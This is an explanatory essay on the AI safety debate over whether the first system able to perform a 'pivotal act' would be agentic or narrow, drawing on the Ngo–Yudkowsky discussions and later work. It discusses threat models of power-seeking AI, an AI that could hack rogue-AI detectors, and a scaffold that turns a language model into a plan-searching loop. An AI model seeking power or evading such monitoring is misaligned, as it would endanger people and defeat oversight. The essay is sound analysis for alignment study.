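# Will the first AI systems able to perform a pivotal task be agentic or narrow? What the question means

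## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI could do great harm and how people might prevent it. One question in the field is whether the first AI system able to perform a pivotal task will be agentic or narrow. A pivotal task is one that would put a lasting end to the danger that someone builds a catastrophic AI. Some in the field hope that a fairly limited system, with no goals of its own, will complete such a task before anyone builds something worse. Others think that any system capable of it would have to be a powerful planner pursuing goals in the world, and so would itself be the danger. The question took its present form in early 2022, in the comments under a blog post, after months of argument set off by a conversation between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

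The question comes from a worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and about the still more capable systems that might follow. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky thinks this is extremely difficult. He began his career trying to build AGI, as Transformer's *Book Review* recounts, and then came to believe that it could be very hard to control and potentially deadly. He and Nate Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book claims that the big AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would mean the end of life on Earth. Even a modest chance of catastrophe is reason enough to want a way to end that risk, so the question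 also matters to people who are less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares.

An agent, in this debate, is a goal-directed system. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behavior as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". A tool just does its job when somebody uses it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), on Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of a superhuman translation app that would not want to take over the world, or even to get better at translating. The review also imagines a whole economy of such services, in which one designs cars and another runs presidential campaigns but would be useless for designing a rocket. Such an economy could exist before the first superintelligent agent.

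### What makes a task pivotal

A world full of excellent tools could still end badly, since a good translation app does nothing to stop somebody from building a dangerous agent the year after. Hence the demand for a task of a special kind. The original term is "pivotal act", and its standard definition is in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia. A pivotal act there is an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that upset the current gameboard, either by settling a win or by drastically raising the chance of one. (Earlier, "pivotal" had covered catastrophes too, which left people without a crisp word for the winning moves.)

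The entry illustrates the idea with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous, and the deck holds many more cards that are not aces, such as chess programs, stock-trading programs, and voice assistants. Someone keeps dealing until an ace appears, however many other cards come up first. A joker that permanently kept any ace from coming up would be pivotal, and so would a card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90%. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

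By this test, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not count. Arbital's candidates include raising human intelligence well beyond that of the cleverest people alive, and a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising. Arbital also lists an AI that scans the brains of, say, fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, so that each could do some eight centuries of work on alignment in a calendar month. This would not by itself end the danger, because the copies might fail, but Arbital counts it because it would change the odds so much. On the stricter definition, under which a pivotal task has to end the danger, the upload is only a very large step towards one.

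The definition is deliberately strict, because people whose favourite project turns out to matter less than they thought will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant through a long chain of effects. Arbital's example is a grant-seeker who works on unemployment among truck drivers and argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile to one another, and hostile countries are harder to keep out of an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but trucking is one small input among thousands. Few people seem to have seen this warning. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread quickly once the 2021 conversations came out, and most people picked it up from context without reading the entry.

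A critic commenting under the same post argued for dropping the term altogether, because it draws an artificial line through the space of possible actions and nudges people towards heroic ones, while complex systems mostly don't become safer through heroic changes. If that is right, there may be no single task that ends the danger, and so no first system to perform it. Ngo's later version of the question mostly avoids this problem, because he asked about a range of tasks and only hoped that a pivotal one was among them.

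On 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky explained to Ngo why he thought such a drastic act would be needed. If AGI becomes possible, and then possible to scale to dangerously superhuman levels, he expected at best a period of three months to two years in which so few actors have it that they could all decide against scaling it far enough to destroy the world. After that, too many people have the code, and one of them scales it that far. Someone therefore has to act within that period to prevent the world from being destroyed when it ends. He thought they would have to use the AGI, because if humans could do this unaided they could do it now, and he knew of no such act.

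His usual example was to build self-replicating nanosystems, machines at the scale of molecules, and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI systems mostly run. He meant it to illustrate the level of power required and the political outrage it would cause, not as a plan. He said that what he really had in mind would be easier to align and just as politically unacceptable.

### From a chat channel to a comment thread

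The conversation took place on the chat platform Discord, in channels that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had set up, and Soares moderated. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one argument as his "main" one when summarising the conversation, because what he argues depends on where the other person is stuck. His arguments here are best read as replies to Ngo.

Ngo opened by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult. He was more hopeful, though, because AIs would at some point be doing most of the work, so people might never face the full difficulty. He proposed discussing a pivotal act of that kind, in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would be even more dangerous than having an AI design nanosystems, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great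 detail. These tasks looked safer to Ngo because they involved "solving intellectual problems" rather than "achieving outcomes in the world". The later question grew out of what he said next. It did not seem implausible to him that people would build AIs that understood the world significantly better than humans do but were significantly less agentic, though he added that "agentic" was quite underspecified. Yudkowsky replied that such a result would teach him very new facts about intelligence that contradicted his current model of it.

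Ngo wrote up his side in a document of 25 September, and *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* records him and Yudkowsky going through it point by point. Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research while they were still much weaker at seeking power. He also thought some narrower pivotal acts, including alignment research, would not require as much agency. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not so fine with one designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could produce. He called these different orders of problem, and thought it no coincidence that only the second had a path to pivotal impact.

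The dispute reached a wider public on 18 January 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed it as though it were a book. *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022) is mainly about the relation between tools and agents. In a comment to Alexander, Ngo said he wanted the AI to "lack a motivational system". He also used the term "pattern-matching", which he later explained as whatever part of general intelligence does not require agency. Both phrases soon appeared in the next discussion.

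That discussion took place under Raymond Arnold's post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Arnold, 2022), which tried to explain what Yudkowsky had meant. The post is a lightly fictionalised dialogue between Arnold and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It claims that solving any hard enough problem involves consequentialist reasoning, which here means selecting plans by predicting their results. The claim extends even to an oracle, a system that only answers questions and leaves the acting to others. The dialogue's example was a plan to cure cancer. Ngo responded with a list of nine tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer counted as one of the dangerous ones.

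Another commenter answered that a powerful enough AI, given almost any task worth doing, would find it easier to gather resources and power than to work on the problem directly. Ngo agreed with nearly all of this but said that it missed his question. He wanted to know, for each of many different tasks X, how agentic the first AI able to do X would be, and he hoped that for some pivotal X the answer would be "not very". It helped him very little to learn that a highly intelligent, highly agentic AI would probably misbehave when given task X, because such an AI would probably misbehave when given almost any task.

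To check their understanding, the commenter then restated the question as whether the first AI that can do task X will be of Type A or Type B. The commenter described the two types as follows, ending each description with "etc".

| Type | Attributes in the original comment |
|---|---|
| A | general, planning, motivational, agentic, models the world, intelligent |
| B | basic, pattern-matching, narrow, dumb, domain-specific, constrained, boxed |

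"Motivational" presumably echoes Ngo's remark to Alexander and means the system has something like drives of its own. A boxed system is one its makers have sealed off from the world except for a tightly controlled channel.

A real system could combine attributes from different rows. "Intelligent" and "dumb" describe how able a system is, "general" and "narrow" how widely its ability reaches, and "agentic" and "motivational" what it does with that ability. "Constrained" and "boxed" describe what people have done to a system, and could apply to a very intelligent one. The commenter, who had almost labelled the types G and N for general and narrow, saw part of this problem and asked Ngo how well those labels fitted. Ngo preferred to speak of a comparative advantage in the task, and did not expect an AI that could do a lot of groundbreaking science to be narrow by the standards of the time. So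 the usual short form of the question, "agentic or narrow", contrasts two terms that may not be opposites, and Ngo did not think his hope depended on narrowness.

### What hangs on the answer

If something like Type B comes first, its makers could use it to perform the pivotal task and end the danger before anybody has to align a powerful agent. That harder problem would remain, but people could take decades to solve it without a rival switching on an unaligned system in the meantime.

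If Type A comes first, the first system that could end the danger could also cause it. Its makers must solve alignment, at least well enough for that one task, before they use it, and they cannot rely on ordinary trial and error. Yudkowsky explained his pessimism by saying that people would have to do dangerous things correctly on the first try, when one mistake would kill everyone, and before easier and deadlier technology spread. They would have three months to two years to do this.

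Yudkowsky agreed that a Type B solution would be valuable. When Ngo asked about an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics, Yudkowsky said that if such a system could perform a pivotal act merely by proving theorems, this would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. But he doubted whether any such act exists. Arbital describes an extreme version, an oracle in a box so tight that it can only output proofs of theorems chosen beforehand. A program checks each proof and then discards it, so humans learn only that the theorem is provable. This is about as safe as a powerful AI could be, but nobody has found an obvious way to save the world with it. If someone did, MIRI would make the device a high priority.

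Safety alone is easy to achieve. Arbital points out that Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it are both perfectly safe, but neither will perform a pivotal act. People who hope for Type B need a task that is big enough to end the danger and that a system can do without having the abilities that would make it dangerous.

Yudkowsky added that he would not know how to build the theorem-prover without killing everybody, so in his view a limited system makes alignment easier but still necessary. Somebody would also have to decide to use the system, and he thinks neither governments nor the public would now accept any sufficiently powerful act. This political problem arises with a tool as much as with an agent.

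Ngo's favoured route makes the choice between the two types less stark. If a system that is not very agentic could do most of the research on alignment, its makers would have a solution by the time they built an agent, and the agent's power would matter much less. Yudkowsky granted that a shallow system that had memorised a great many patterns of proof might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach, but he denied that helping to solve alignment significantly resembles that.

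## Which tasks count as pivotal, and does the answer depend on the task?

Whether the first system able to do a task will be agentic depends on the task. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters for decades and have never done anything but play chess. A program that could take over a country would be another matter. Ngo built his reply to Arnold's dialogue around this point. He asked readers of *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* to go through the post and put each of nine tasks in the place of "cure cancer":

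1. win a chess game against a grandmaster
2. write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
3. solve the Riemann hypothesis
4. found a billion-dollar company
5. cure cancer
6. found a ten-trillion-dollar company
7. take over the USA
8. solve the alignment problem
9. take over the galaxy

The dialogue's argument has the same form for each task. Most plans that would work involve acquiring resources and power, and most ways of doing that are bad for people, so a search for a working plan will probably find a dangerous one. Ngo thought this argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem, and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it held for the galaxy. That left five tasks in between, and the argument itself gives no way to tell which of them it holds for.

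Ngo argued that a system less agentic than a human scientist might still beat humans at cancer research, even if humans need a great deal of agency to cure a disease. He pointed out that evolution did very little to fit humans for abstract thought, which is why chess programs beat them so easily. He also found it suspicious that the tasks beyond Yudkowsky's line are ones that Einstein can do and most people can't. In a second conversation, Ngo argued that people of low intelligence and Einstein have much the same kind of brain, so it would be odd if the limit of narrow AI fell in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit lay below even people of low intelligence. AI systems now prove theorems that would make a mathematician's career, according to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong. So either Yudkowsky set the limit too low,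 or these systems are more general than the ones he had in mind.

Another commenter under Arnold's post guessed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it, while starting a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the world. Others broadly agreed, though one rated the poem as riskier than the theorem, because a system might find it easier to manipulate people into raving about a poem than to write a great one.

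Ngo said that all this made sense except for where the line was drawn, and asked why danger doesn't begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky. Tasks can be roughly ordered by difficulty and entanglement, but that doesn't tell us how far down the list a safe system can go. Another commenter admitted that no one knows the exact threshold, but suggested that founding a billion-dollar company should lie beyond it. A special-purpose algorithm that traded shares very well might make a billion dollars, so the commenter added that the company had to sell an actual product in an established industry with plenty of competition. On this view, outwitting competitors is close to outwitting humans in general. Much therefore depends on how a task is described, since "found a billion-dollar company" covers both a trading algorithm and a manufacturer.

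Ngo was asking about AI that people can actually build, and ordinary chess programs don't drug grandmasters or protect their servers from being switched off. Some commenters thought that even chess was unsafe because an arbitrarily powerful optimiser might do these things.

Few of the nine tasks seem pivotal. Beating a grandmaster or curing cancer would not reduce the danger. Taking over the USA or the galaxy might end it, but a system that could do either would be about as agentic as a system can be. Solving alignment is the interesting case. A commenter suggested that it might be like chess, which is hard for humans but needs no agentic plan. Ngo thought this possible, although alignment is clearly much harder than chess, and he called it an open question whether alignment is harder than "kill everyone". The reply was that killing everyone ought to be easy, because humans survive only within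 a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and other conditions. If so, a system able to solve alignment could probably also kill everyone, and Ngo's hope would then depend on how well its makers had directed it at the right task.

### What separates mathematics from science

In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky had already tried to explain why some intellectual tasks are more dangerous than others. Ngo began with theorem-proving because it was the clearer case, but he mainly wanted to discuss scientific problems, with alignment as a particularly hard example. Yudkowsky asked him to predict why science would look much thornier than theorem-proving.

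Ngo guessed that it was because humans have to understand and judge the results. A program can check a formal proof line by line, so a false proof fails however persuasive it looks. But a scientific theory has to convince people, and a system that learns to convince people has learned a skill it can use elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepted this as one factor and added two more. The first was that forming scientific hypotheses requires a system to model the real world, whereas a theorem-prover can work without knowing that planets or programmers exist. The second was that to design an experiment, a system has to search for a set-up whose consequences would distinguish between two hypotheses, which is already planning by expected effects.

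Mathematics also involves goals. People prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and Yudkowsky thought an artificial mathematician would need some outer program to direct its search. But he thought such a program could plausibly be powerful without reflecting on itself, since its goals would concern only formal objects.

Ngo saw no sharp boundary between the two fields. He said modelling the world is a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to humans running around in bodies. A file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, is very different from the sights and sounds that reach a body. Yudkowsky granted that a system that only studied observations it had not helped cause would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". Training might still produce an active scientist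 by accident, if that were a simple way of doing the job.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about what a small amount of science requires. Ngo said that good science takes much less causal impact on the world than running a company. Yudkowsky thought the amount of impact mattered little compared with the abilities needed to have any impact of that kind. Similarly, making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not have been much easier than making a hundred million. Ngo's position requires that a system can have just a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world, and he knew that Yudkowsky would not accept this.

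### The candidates compared

The table compares four candidate tasks on these features and shows whether each would end the danger. The entries for the proof and for existing data follow Yudkowsky's remarks closely, while those for alignment research and engineering extend them.

| Task | Models the real world? | Invents hypotheses about it? | Designs experiments? | Needs people to judge the result? | Would it end the danger? |
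|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine-checkable proof that saves the world | No | No | No | No | Yes, but only by assumption |
| Analysis of data already collected | To some extent | Yes | No | Usually | No known case |
| Alignment research | Yes, including AI systems and people | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a great extent | Perhaps, if developers use the results |
| Large-scale engineering ("melt all GPUs") | Yes, in full detail | Yes | Yes | Success is plain to see, but safety has to be judged beforehand | Probably, since Yudkowsky chose it for its power |

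Nobody knows how to save the world with the tasks that look safest. One example is proving the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory. To make the proof pivotal, Yudkowsky had to invent a story in which aliens promise an aligned superintelligence to anyone who gives them a machine-readable proof.

At least one proposal does without the aliens. In April 2022 the LessWrong user azsantosk published *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, which proposes using a theorem-prover to make $100 billion or more. The money would pay for a private or multinational intelligence agency that watches for dangerous AI research and works towards an international ban. (The post puts the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion.) The prover would help the agency by attacking common forms of cryptography and finding unknown flaws in software. A commenter objected that these were two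 plans, one for getting rich and one for saving the world with the money, and that a billionaire could fund the second without any AI. The objection seems right, because the theorem-prover would do only the safe part of the work. People would still have to persuade and police the world's governments, and azsantosk admitted to having thought much less about that.

Alignment research is Ngo's own candidate, though he conceded that he had not been very specific. It scores badly on every feature, and there are further reasons to doubt that skill at mathematics will carry over to it. Researchers in most fields choose problems that look just about solvable. Paul Christiano notes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that people chose alignment because it was important, so nobody has made sure that it can be solved. In the 2026 discussion among mathematicians, one commenter complained that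 many of the open problems were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician felt the same. One example was counterlogicals, which concern what would follow if a logically impossible statement were true. Since no such things exist, somebody has to decide on philosophical grounds what properties they should have before there is anything to prove.

But alignment research, like founding a company, consists of many tasks. A system like a theorem prover can work on a problem once someone has stated it formally. Choosing the problem and judging whether the formal version is still relevant to real AI are much closer to science. Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much people can learn in advance. He accepts that they have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. If he is right, much of the research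 can proceed by trial and error on weaker systems.

The argument that the system must be a powerful thinker is more detailed for engineering tasks. When Ngo asked what thinking steps would be needed to invent nanotechnology, Yudkowsky listed discarding the generalisations behind earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. The system would have to do this in unfamiliar fields where simulating a billion practice examples would be impractical. He asked why a system that could do all this would not also notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, falls far short because it lacks both the necessary concepts and any machinery for inventing them.

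Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he still expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems, such as training a second system to supply the simulations that the first one lacks. Yudkowsky replied that if there are too few examples to train the first system, there are also too few to train one that generates examples. This is a good reason to think that inventing nanotechnology takes something like Type A. It doesn't settle whether engineering in general does. Yudkowsky also never named the easier act he had in mind, so nobody else can check whether that act does.

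People have continued to propose candidates. LessWrong's index page *Pivotal Acts* lists a September 2024 question about whether bacteria that decompose metal would count, and an August 2025 post by the user otto.barten that offers "a better version" of the pivotal act. In the 2026 discussion, one commenter wanted mathematicians to work on preventing anyone from building superintelligence soon and on augmenting human intelligence. Another participant doubted that brain implants would ever spread widely, because developing them requires experiments on humans, which the participant expected governments to ban. In the view of a commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a treaty to stop AI development worldwide becomes more likely as more technical experts come to prefer an indefinite stop to doing one's best with alignment. People would carry out a treaty and most of the work on human intelligence,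 and both could start without a new kind of AI.

### Is there a weak pivotal task?

Yudkowsky denies that any safely limited system could perform a pivotal task. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, he wrote that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that a system too weak to be dangerous could perform and that would still prevent everybody else from destroying the world a year later. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and thinks it is correct. The argument is that people can't do the task unaided, because others of roughly equal ability don't want to be stopped. They would need a system that can work out things they could not, and a system that powerful can't be safe simply by being weak.

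Power need not be the single quantity that it is in the argument. By Yudkowsky's own account, a theorem-prover could be far better than humans at proofs without being agentic. He rules it out because he knows of no pivotal task that consists only of proofs, which is a claim about what tasks exist. A long search without success is some evidence for that claim, but the search has been limited. According to azsantosk, almost nobody was looking for uses of a theorem-prover, because this takes deep knowledge of two fields and would bring little profit until the prover existed. Strong provers now exist, so there is more reason to look. The suggestions in the 2026 discussion were still to stop AI research, augment human intelligence or work on the theory of alignment, rather than to prove a particular theorem.

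A second weakness is the premise that people can't do the task now, which depends on politics and could change. Soares listed how easily politics, or AI that isn't frightening, could end the period of danger as one of the two big cruxes of the second conversation. Yudkowsky partly conceded that politics could at least interrupt it. He agreed that if governments controlled all the chips used for training, the great powers might keep AGI to themselves for seven years, even while better software cut the hardware requirement by a factor of 44, a figure taken from an OpenAI estimate of past progress. But he said the AGI would have to resemble nuclear weapons, with a clearly marked point at which it became catastrophic and no temptation to turn it up further. He also thought governments would need to lock down individual GPUs after the next fundamental advance in software, and he would not have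 been surprised if people eventually got AGI running on a home computer from 1995.

Controlling chips would delay the danger without ending it, so it is not a pivotal task on the strict definition. Yudkowsky's claim is fairly convincing for any single act by a single weak system, but much less so for a weak system combined with several years of delay and a lot of human effort.

### Many ordinary steps

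Critch objects to the assumption that one actor has to do everything. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) criticizes an argument that he had heard from dozens of people. They reasoned that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably do so. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everybody else's hardware. Critch accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. He argues that well before AGI, a company will probably develop capabilities that surprise people, and can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. The outsiders can then help to regulate the technology.

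Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. Rival companies learn that someone intends to attack them, so they hurry and take more risks. The company planning the act has to hire people willing to carry it out, and they may distrust one another. Critch does want humanity to have tools for shutting down runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones who plan to build them.

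Critch's second post calls the alternative a pivotal process, in which many institutions each contribute part of a large change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices is ready to use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies would design, build and install the parts. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that this would be enough.

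Yudkowsky thought Critch's proposal sounded milder than "burn all GPUs" only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are. Another commenter said the pulse devices would in practice be something like missiles, which would be a problem if the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. A third argued that any system able to detect rogue AI would have to be large, complicated and fed with data from everywhere, so a clever enough AI could hack it.

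Some evidence suggests that demonstrations move outsiders, as Critch expected. The mathematician who started the 2026 discussion recalled that a year earlier colleagues had responded to talk of AI catastrophe with incredulous stares, and that they now also asked what they should do. But according to the same post, leading mathematicians are joining AI companies without having thought about the risk for five minutes, so alarm does not reliably lead to caution. A sceptic commenting on Critch's first post had complained that "humanity should do X" is not a plan when most organisations don't care. The record of arms control is mixed. Carl Shulman, who joined the second conversation, said that the biological weapons treaties had no provisions for verification because the great powers didn't care much about them, whereas verification of nuclear and chemical weapons did work.

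The lack of any past pivotal act is weak evidence for either side. A defender of the idea, commenting on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, replied that AGI is new in history and has its own dynamics. That is fair, but this novelty also makes the record of arms control a weaker guide to what a pivotal process could achieve.

If Critch is right, there may be no single system to classify as agentic or narrow. A commenter on his first post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited ability of either kind would not need the other, but any realistic plan needs some of both. Greater agreement among governments and companies reduces what their AI has to do.

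The question then applies to each step. Governments could install pulse devices without any advanced AI. Securing software partly involves proving things about programs, and a machine can check those proofs. One commenter argued that engineers can already build simple systems that are effectively impossible to hack. Finding a rogue AI that is trying to hide is much harder and requires a detailed model of the world and of an opponent. If any indispensable step needs a powerful agent, Yudkowsky's problem applies in full to that step. Even if none does, the kind of AI that arrives first still matters, because the whole process has to be finished before somebody builds an agent that can stop it.

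## What does it mean for a system to be agentic?

In a summary written a few days after his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo explained that by agency he roughly meant large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. More fully, a system is agentic to the extent that it chooses actions by how well it expects them to bring about some outcome, and keeps doing so over a long period and as circumstances change. A system can have some of these properties without the others, so people who disagree about whether the first system able to do a pivotal task will be agentic may have different properties in mind.

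### Six properties that can come apart

Ngo had already split agency into six factors, in a series of essays on AI safety from 2020.

| Factor | What it involves | What lacking it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A person who only does things they have seen others do |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their predicted results | A person who keeps a promise whatever comes of it |
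| Scale | Taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future | A robot whose goal concerns only this cup and this table |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan that looks best | A program that does good experiments for a day and after a week has lost track of what it was doing |
| Self-awareness | Understanding that one is part of the world and affects it | A superb model of physics that leaves itself out of the picture |
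| Flexibility | Changing the plan when circumstances change | An insect that repeats a fixed routine after somebody has disturbed it |

Each factor is a matter of degree. Ngo thought that a calculator probably has none of them, while a satnav is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. An oracle could lack planning or consequentialism. He also distinguished how agentic an AI is from what its goals are, so a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never try to gain power.

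Scale is probably the hardest factor to define. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives. Hardly anyone does, and Ngo thought this was often because people just want a coffee, within the usual limits, rather than the greatest possible probability of getting one. He suggested that an AI trained to solve mathematical problems, with no opportunity to seize extra computers during training, might likewise learn the goal of solving them by thinking, or it might learn the goal of solving them by any means possible. He was unsure which to expect.

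In a 2021 report on whether AI might seek power, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used two broader terms. A system does "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has "strategic awareness" if those models show fairly accurately what it would gain by getting and keeping power over people and its surroundings. A warehouse robot could have only the first, and an oracle that knew a great deal about politics could have only the second. Carlsmith also warned that confusion about concepts like agency was one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead people.

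More recent accounts also treat agency as a combination of several properties. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), divide it into affordances (roughly, the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that an AI needs all three to be catastrophically dangerous, so their own design, "Scientist AI", is meant to work without goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and settled on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including representing the environment, planning, learning from surprises and working without outside control. They call a robotic vacuum cleaner a very modest kind of agent, since it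 maps the room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty. AlphaFold doesn't usually count as an agent, because it only makes predictions.

All of these writers think that agency involves goals and comes in degrees, and none of them requires a humanlike mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say outright that a robot could do complicated work in a room without humanlike beliefs about the room.

The definitions differ on whether power and skill are part of agency. Efficacy, generality and intelligence each appear in at least one definition, but none is in Ngo's. This matters for the question about pivotal tasks because any system that can perform one must be very effective at something. If effectiveness is part of agency, that system is partly agentic by definition. Only a definition like Ngo's allows for the highly capable but not very agentic system he hoped for.

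### Outcomes and the machinery behind them

It is a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs to catch flies, but nothing predicted that the webs would work. Natural selection kept the genes of spiders whose webs had caught flies before. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* calls this "pseudoconsequentialism". Another example is a program that learns the video game Pong by repeating whatever won last time, perhaps with no explicit model of what will happen if it moves the paddle. A chess program that searches far ahead, by contrast, chooses each move by its predicted result.

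The two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart from the outside until their surroundings change. Natural selection did not immediately adapt human genes to birth control when people started using it, and those genes still reflect an environment that no longer exists. A planner that understood what had happened would have changed its plan.

Some philosophers define agency by behaviour alone. According to Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent. Ngo found this of limited use for AI, because people can make such predictions only if they already have some idea of the system's goals, and nobody knows what goals a future neural network will have. He preferred to ask what kind of thinking goes on inside the system.

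Yudkowsky mostly focuses on outcomes, for a different reason. He used to ask people to imagine a paperclip-maximising AI as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind and wants nothing, but it would be at least as dangerous as the AI. When a reader of the conversation suggested separate names for systems that are good at producing outcomes and systems that evaluate and decide internally, Yudkowsky asked him to forget about the second category for now and "understand the work before understanding the engines".

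Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed the distinction using a cat as an example. Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex does impressive things by recognising patterns rather than searching for a good result. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it was no coincidence that no animal consists entirely of visual cortex. The whole cat finds movements that will catch the mouse. Someone inspecting its brain piece by piece might never find the part that searches, because each failed hunt may adjust small parts throughout the brain, and the cat later looks up the adjusted patterns.

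The cat is a good reason not to declare an AI harmless just because nobody has found a planner inside it. But the purely behavioural definition makes this report's question trivial. A pivotal task is a large and specific outcome, so any system that reliably brought one about would be agentic by that definition. The question is only interesting if it is about structure, meaning whether the system has to predict, evaluate and choose, and over how wide a range of matters.

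### Being able to pursue a goal and being disposed to

A crime novelist can work out a good plan for robbing a bank without being inclined to rob one. In later work, Carlsmith made the similar point that language models may be able to plan in some ways without any plan driving what they write. He argued that an AI can go rogue deliberately only if it considers doing so, its plans drive its behaviour, and its later behaviour is consistent enough to carry them out. A very capable system could fail any of these conditions.

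Language models pick up much of this disposition late in training. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model that has only learned to imitate human text is not goal-directed, even if that text describes people pursuing goals. Developers typically make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly.

Yudkowsky doubts that a missing disposition gives much protection. If an AI is built to drive only red cars, its skill will still be extremely close to the skill needed to drive blue ones, should its thinking ever turn to them. Similarly, an AI that plans superbly but never plans against people may need only a small change to start doing so. A missing ability is harder to gain by accident. The scientific AI in Ngo's example, which loses track of what it is doing after a week, lacks an ability, because he imagined that its training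 had never rewarded long-term memory.

Ngo's description of an AI that isn't very agentic would therefore fit both a system that can't pursue large goals over long periods and one that can but doesn't. The first is safer. Yudkowsky noted, however, that even a deliberate limit on memory can let information through if something the system can still access depends on events it was supposed to forget.

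### The model and the system around it

People rarely use a language model entirely by itself. Other software decides what text to give it and what to do with the answers, and the combination can have properties that the model lacks. In an online discussion about whether melting all the GPUs would take an agent, one participant suggested that a future language model could produce the plan without being one. The proposal was to ask for thousands of plans, rate them, break them into steps and evaluate again. One way to fill in the details is this:

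1. A short program sends the model a description of the goal and asks for a plan. It does this 5,000 times, and because the model's output is partly random, it gets many different plans.
2. The program sends each plan back in a fresh request and asks how likely it is to work, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model has no record of having written it.
3. The program sorts the plans by score and throws away all but the best ten.
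4. It asks the model to break each of these into steps, to suggest alternatives for every step and to rate the alternatives.
5. It assembles the best steps into new plans, has the model rate those, and returns to step 4 until the scores stop rising.

No single request in this procedure has to involve pursuing the goal. The model might write a document in one request and grade a document in another. But the program keeps the goal fixed, compares thousands of options by their predicted results and discards the worse ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that goal-directedness requires a persistent state to keep track of what the system values. Here that state is a line of text in an ordinary program. They also note that software can make even an untuned language model behave in a goal-directed way by putting the goals into its input at every turn.

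The search can also be far more powerful than any one request. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the model suggests a thousand versions of each. If the model can rate each step separately, the program needs only 10,000 ratings to choose among 10^30 possible plans.

Of the traits on Ngo's list, the loop has planning and consequentialism. It lacks flexibility, because it receives no feedback on how its plans turn out, and it may have no model of itself. If someone lets the program carry out the steps and feeds the results back to the model, the loop becomes what engineers call an agent loop and can change its plan when a step fails.

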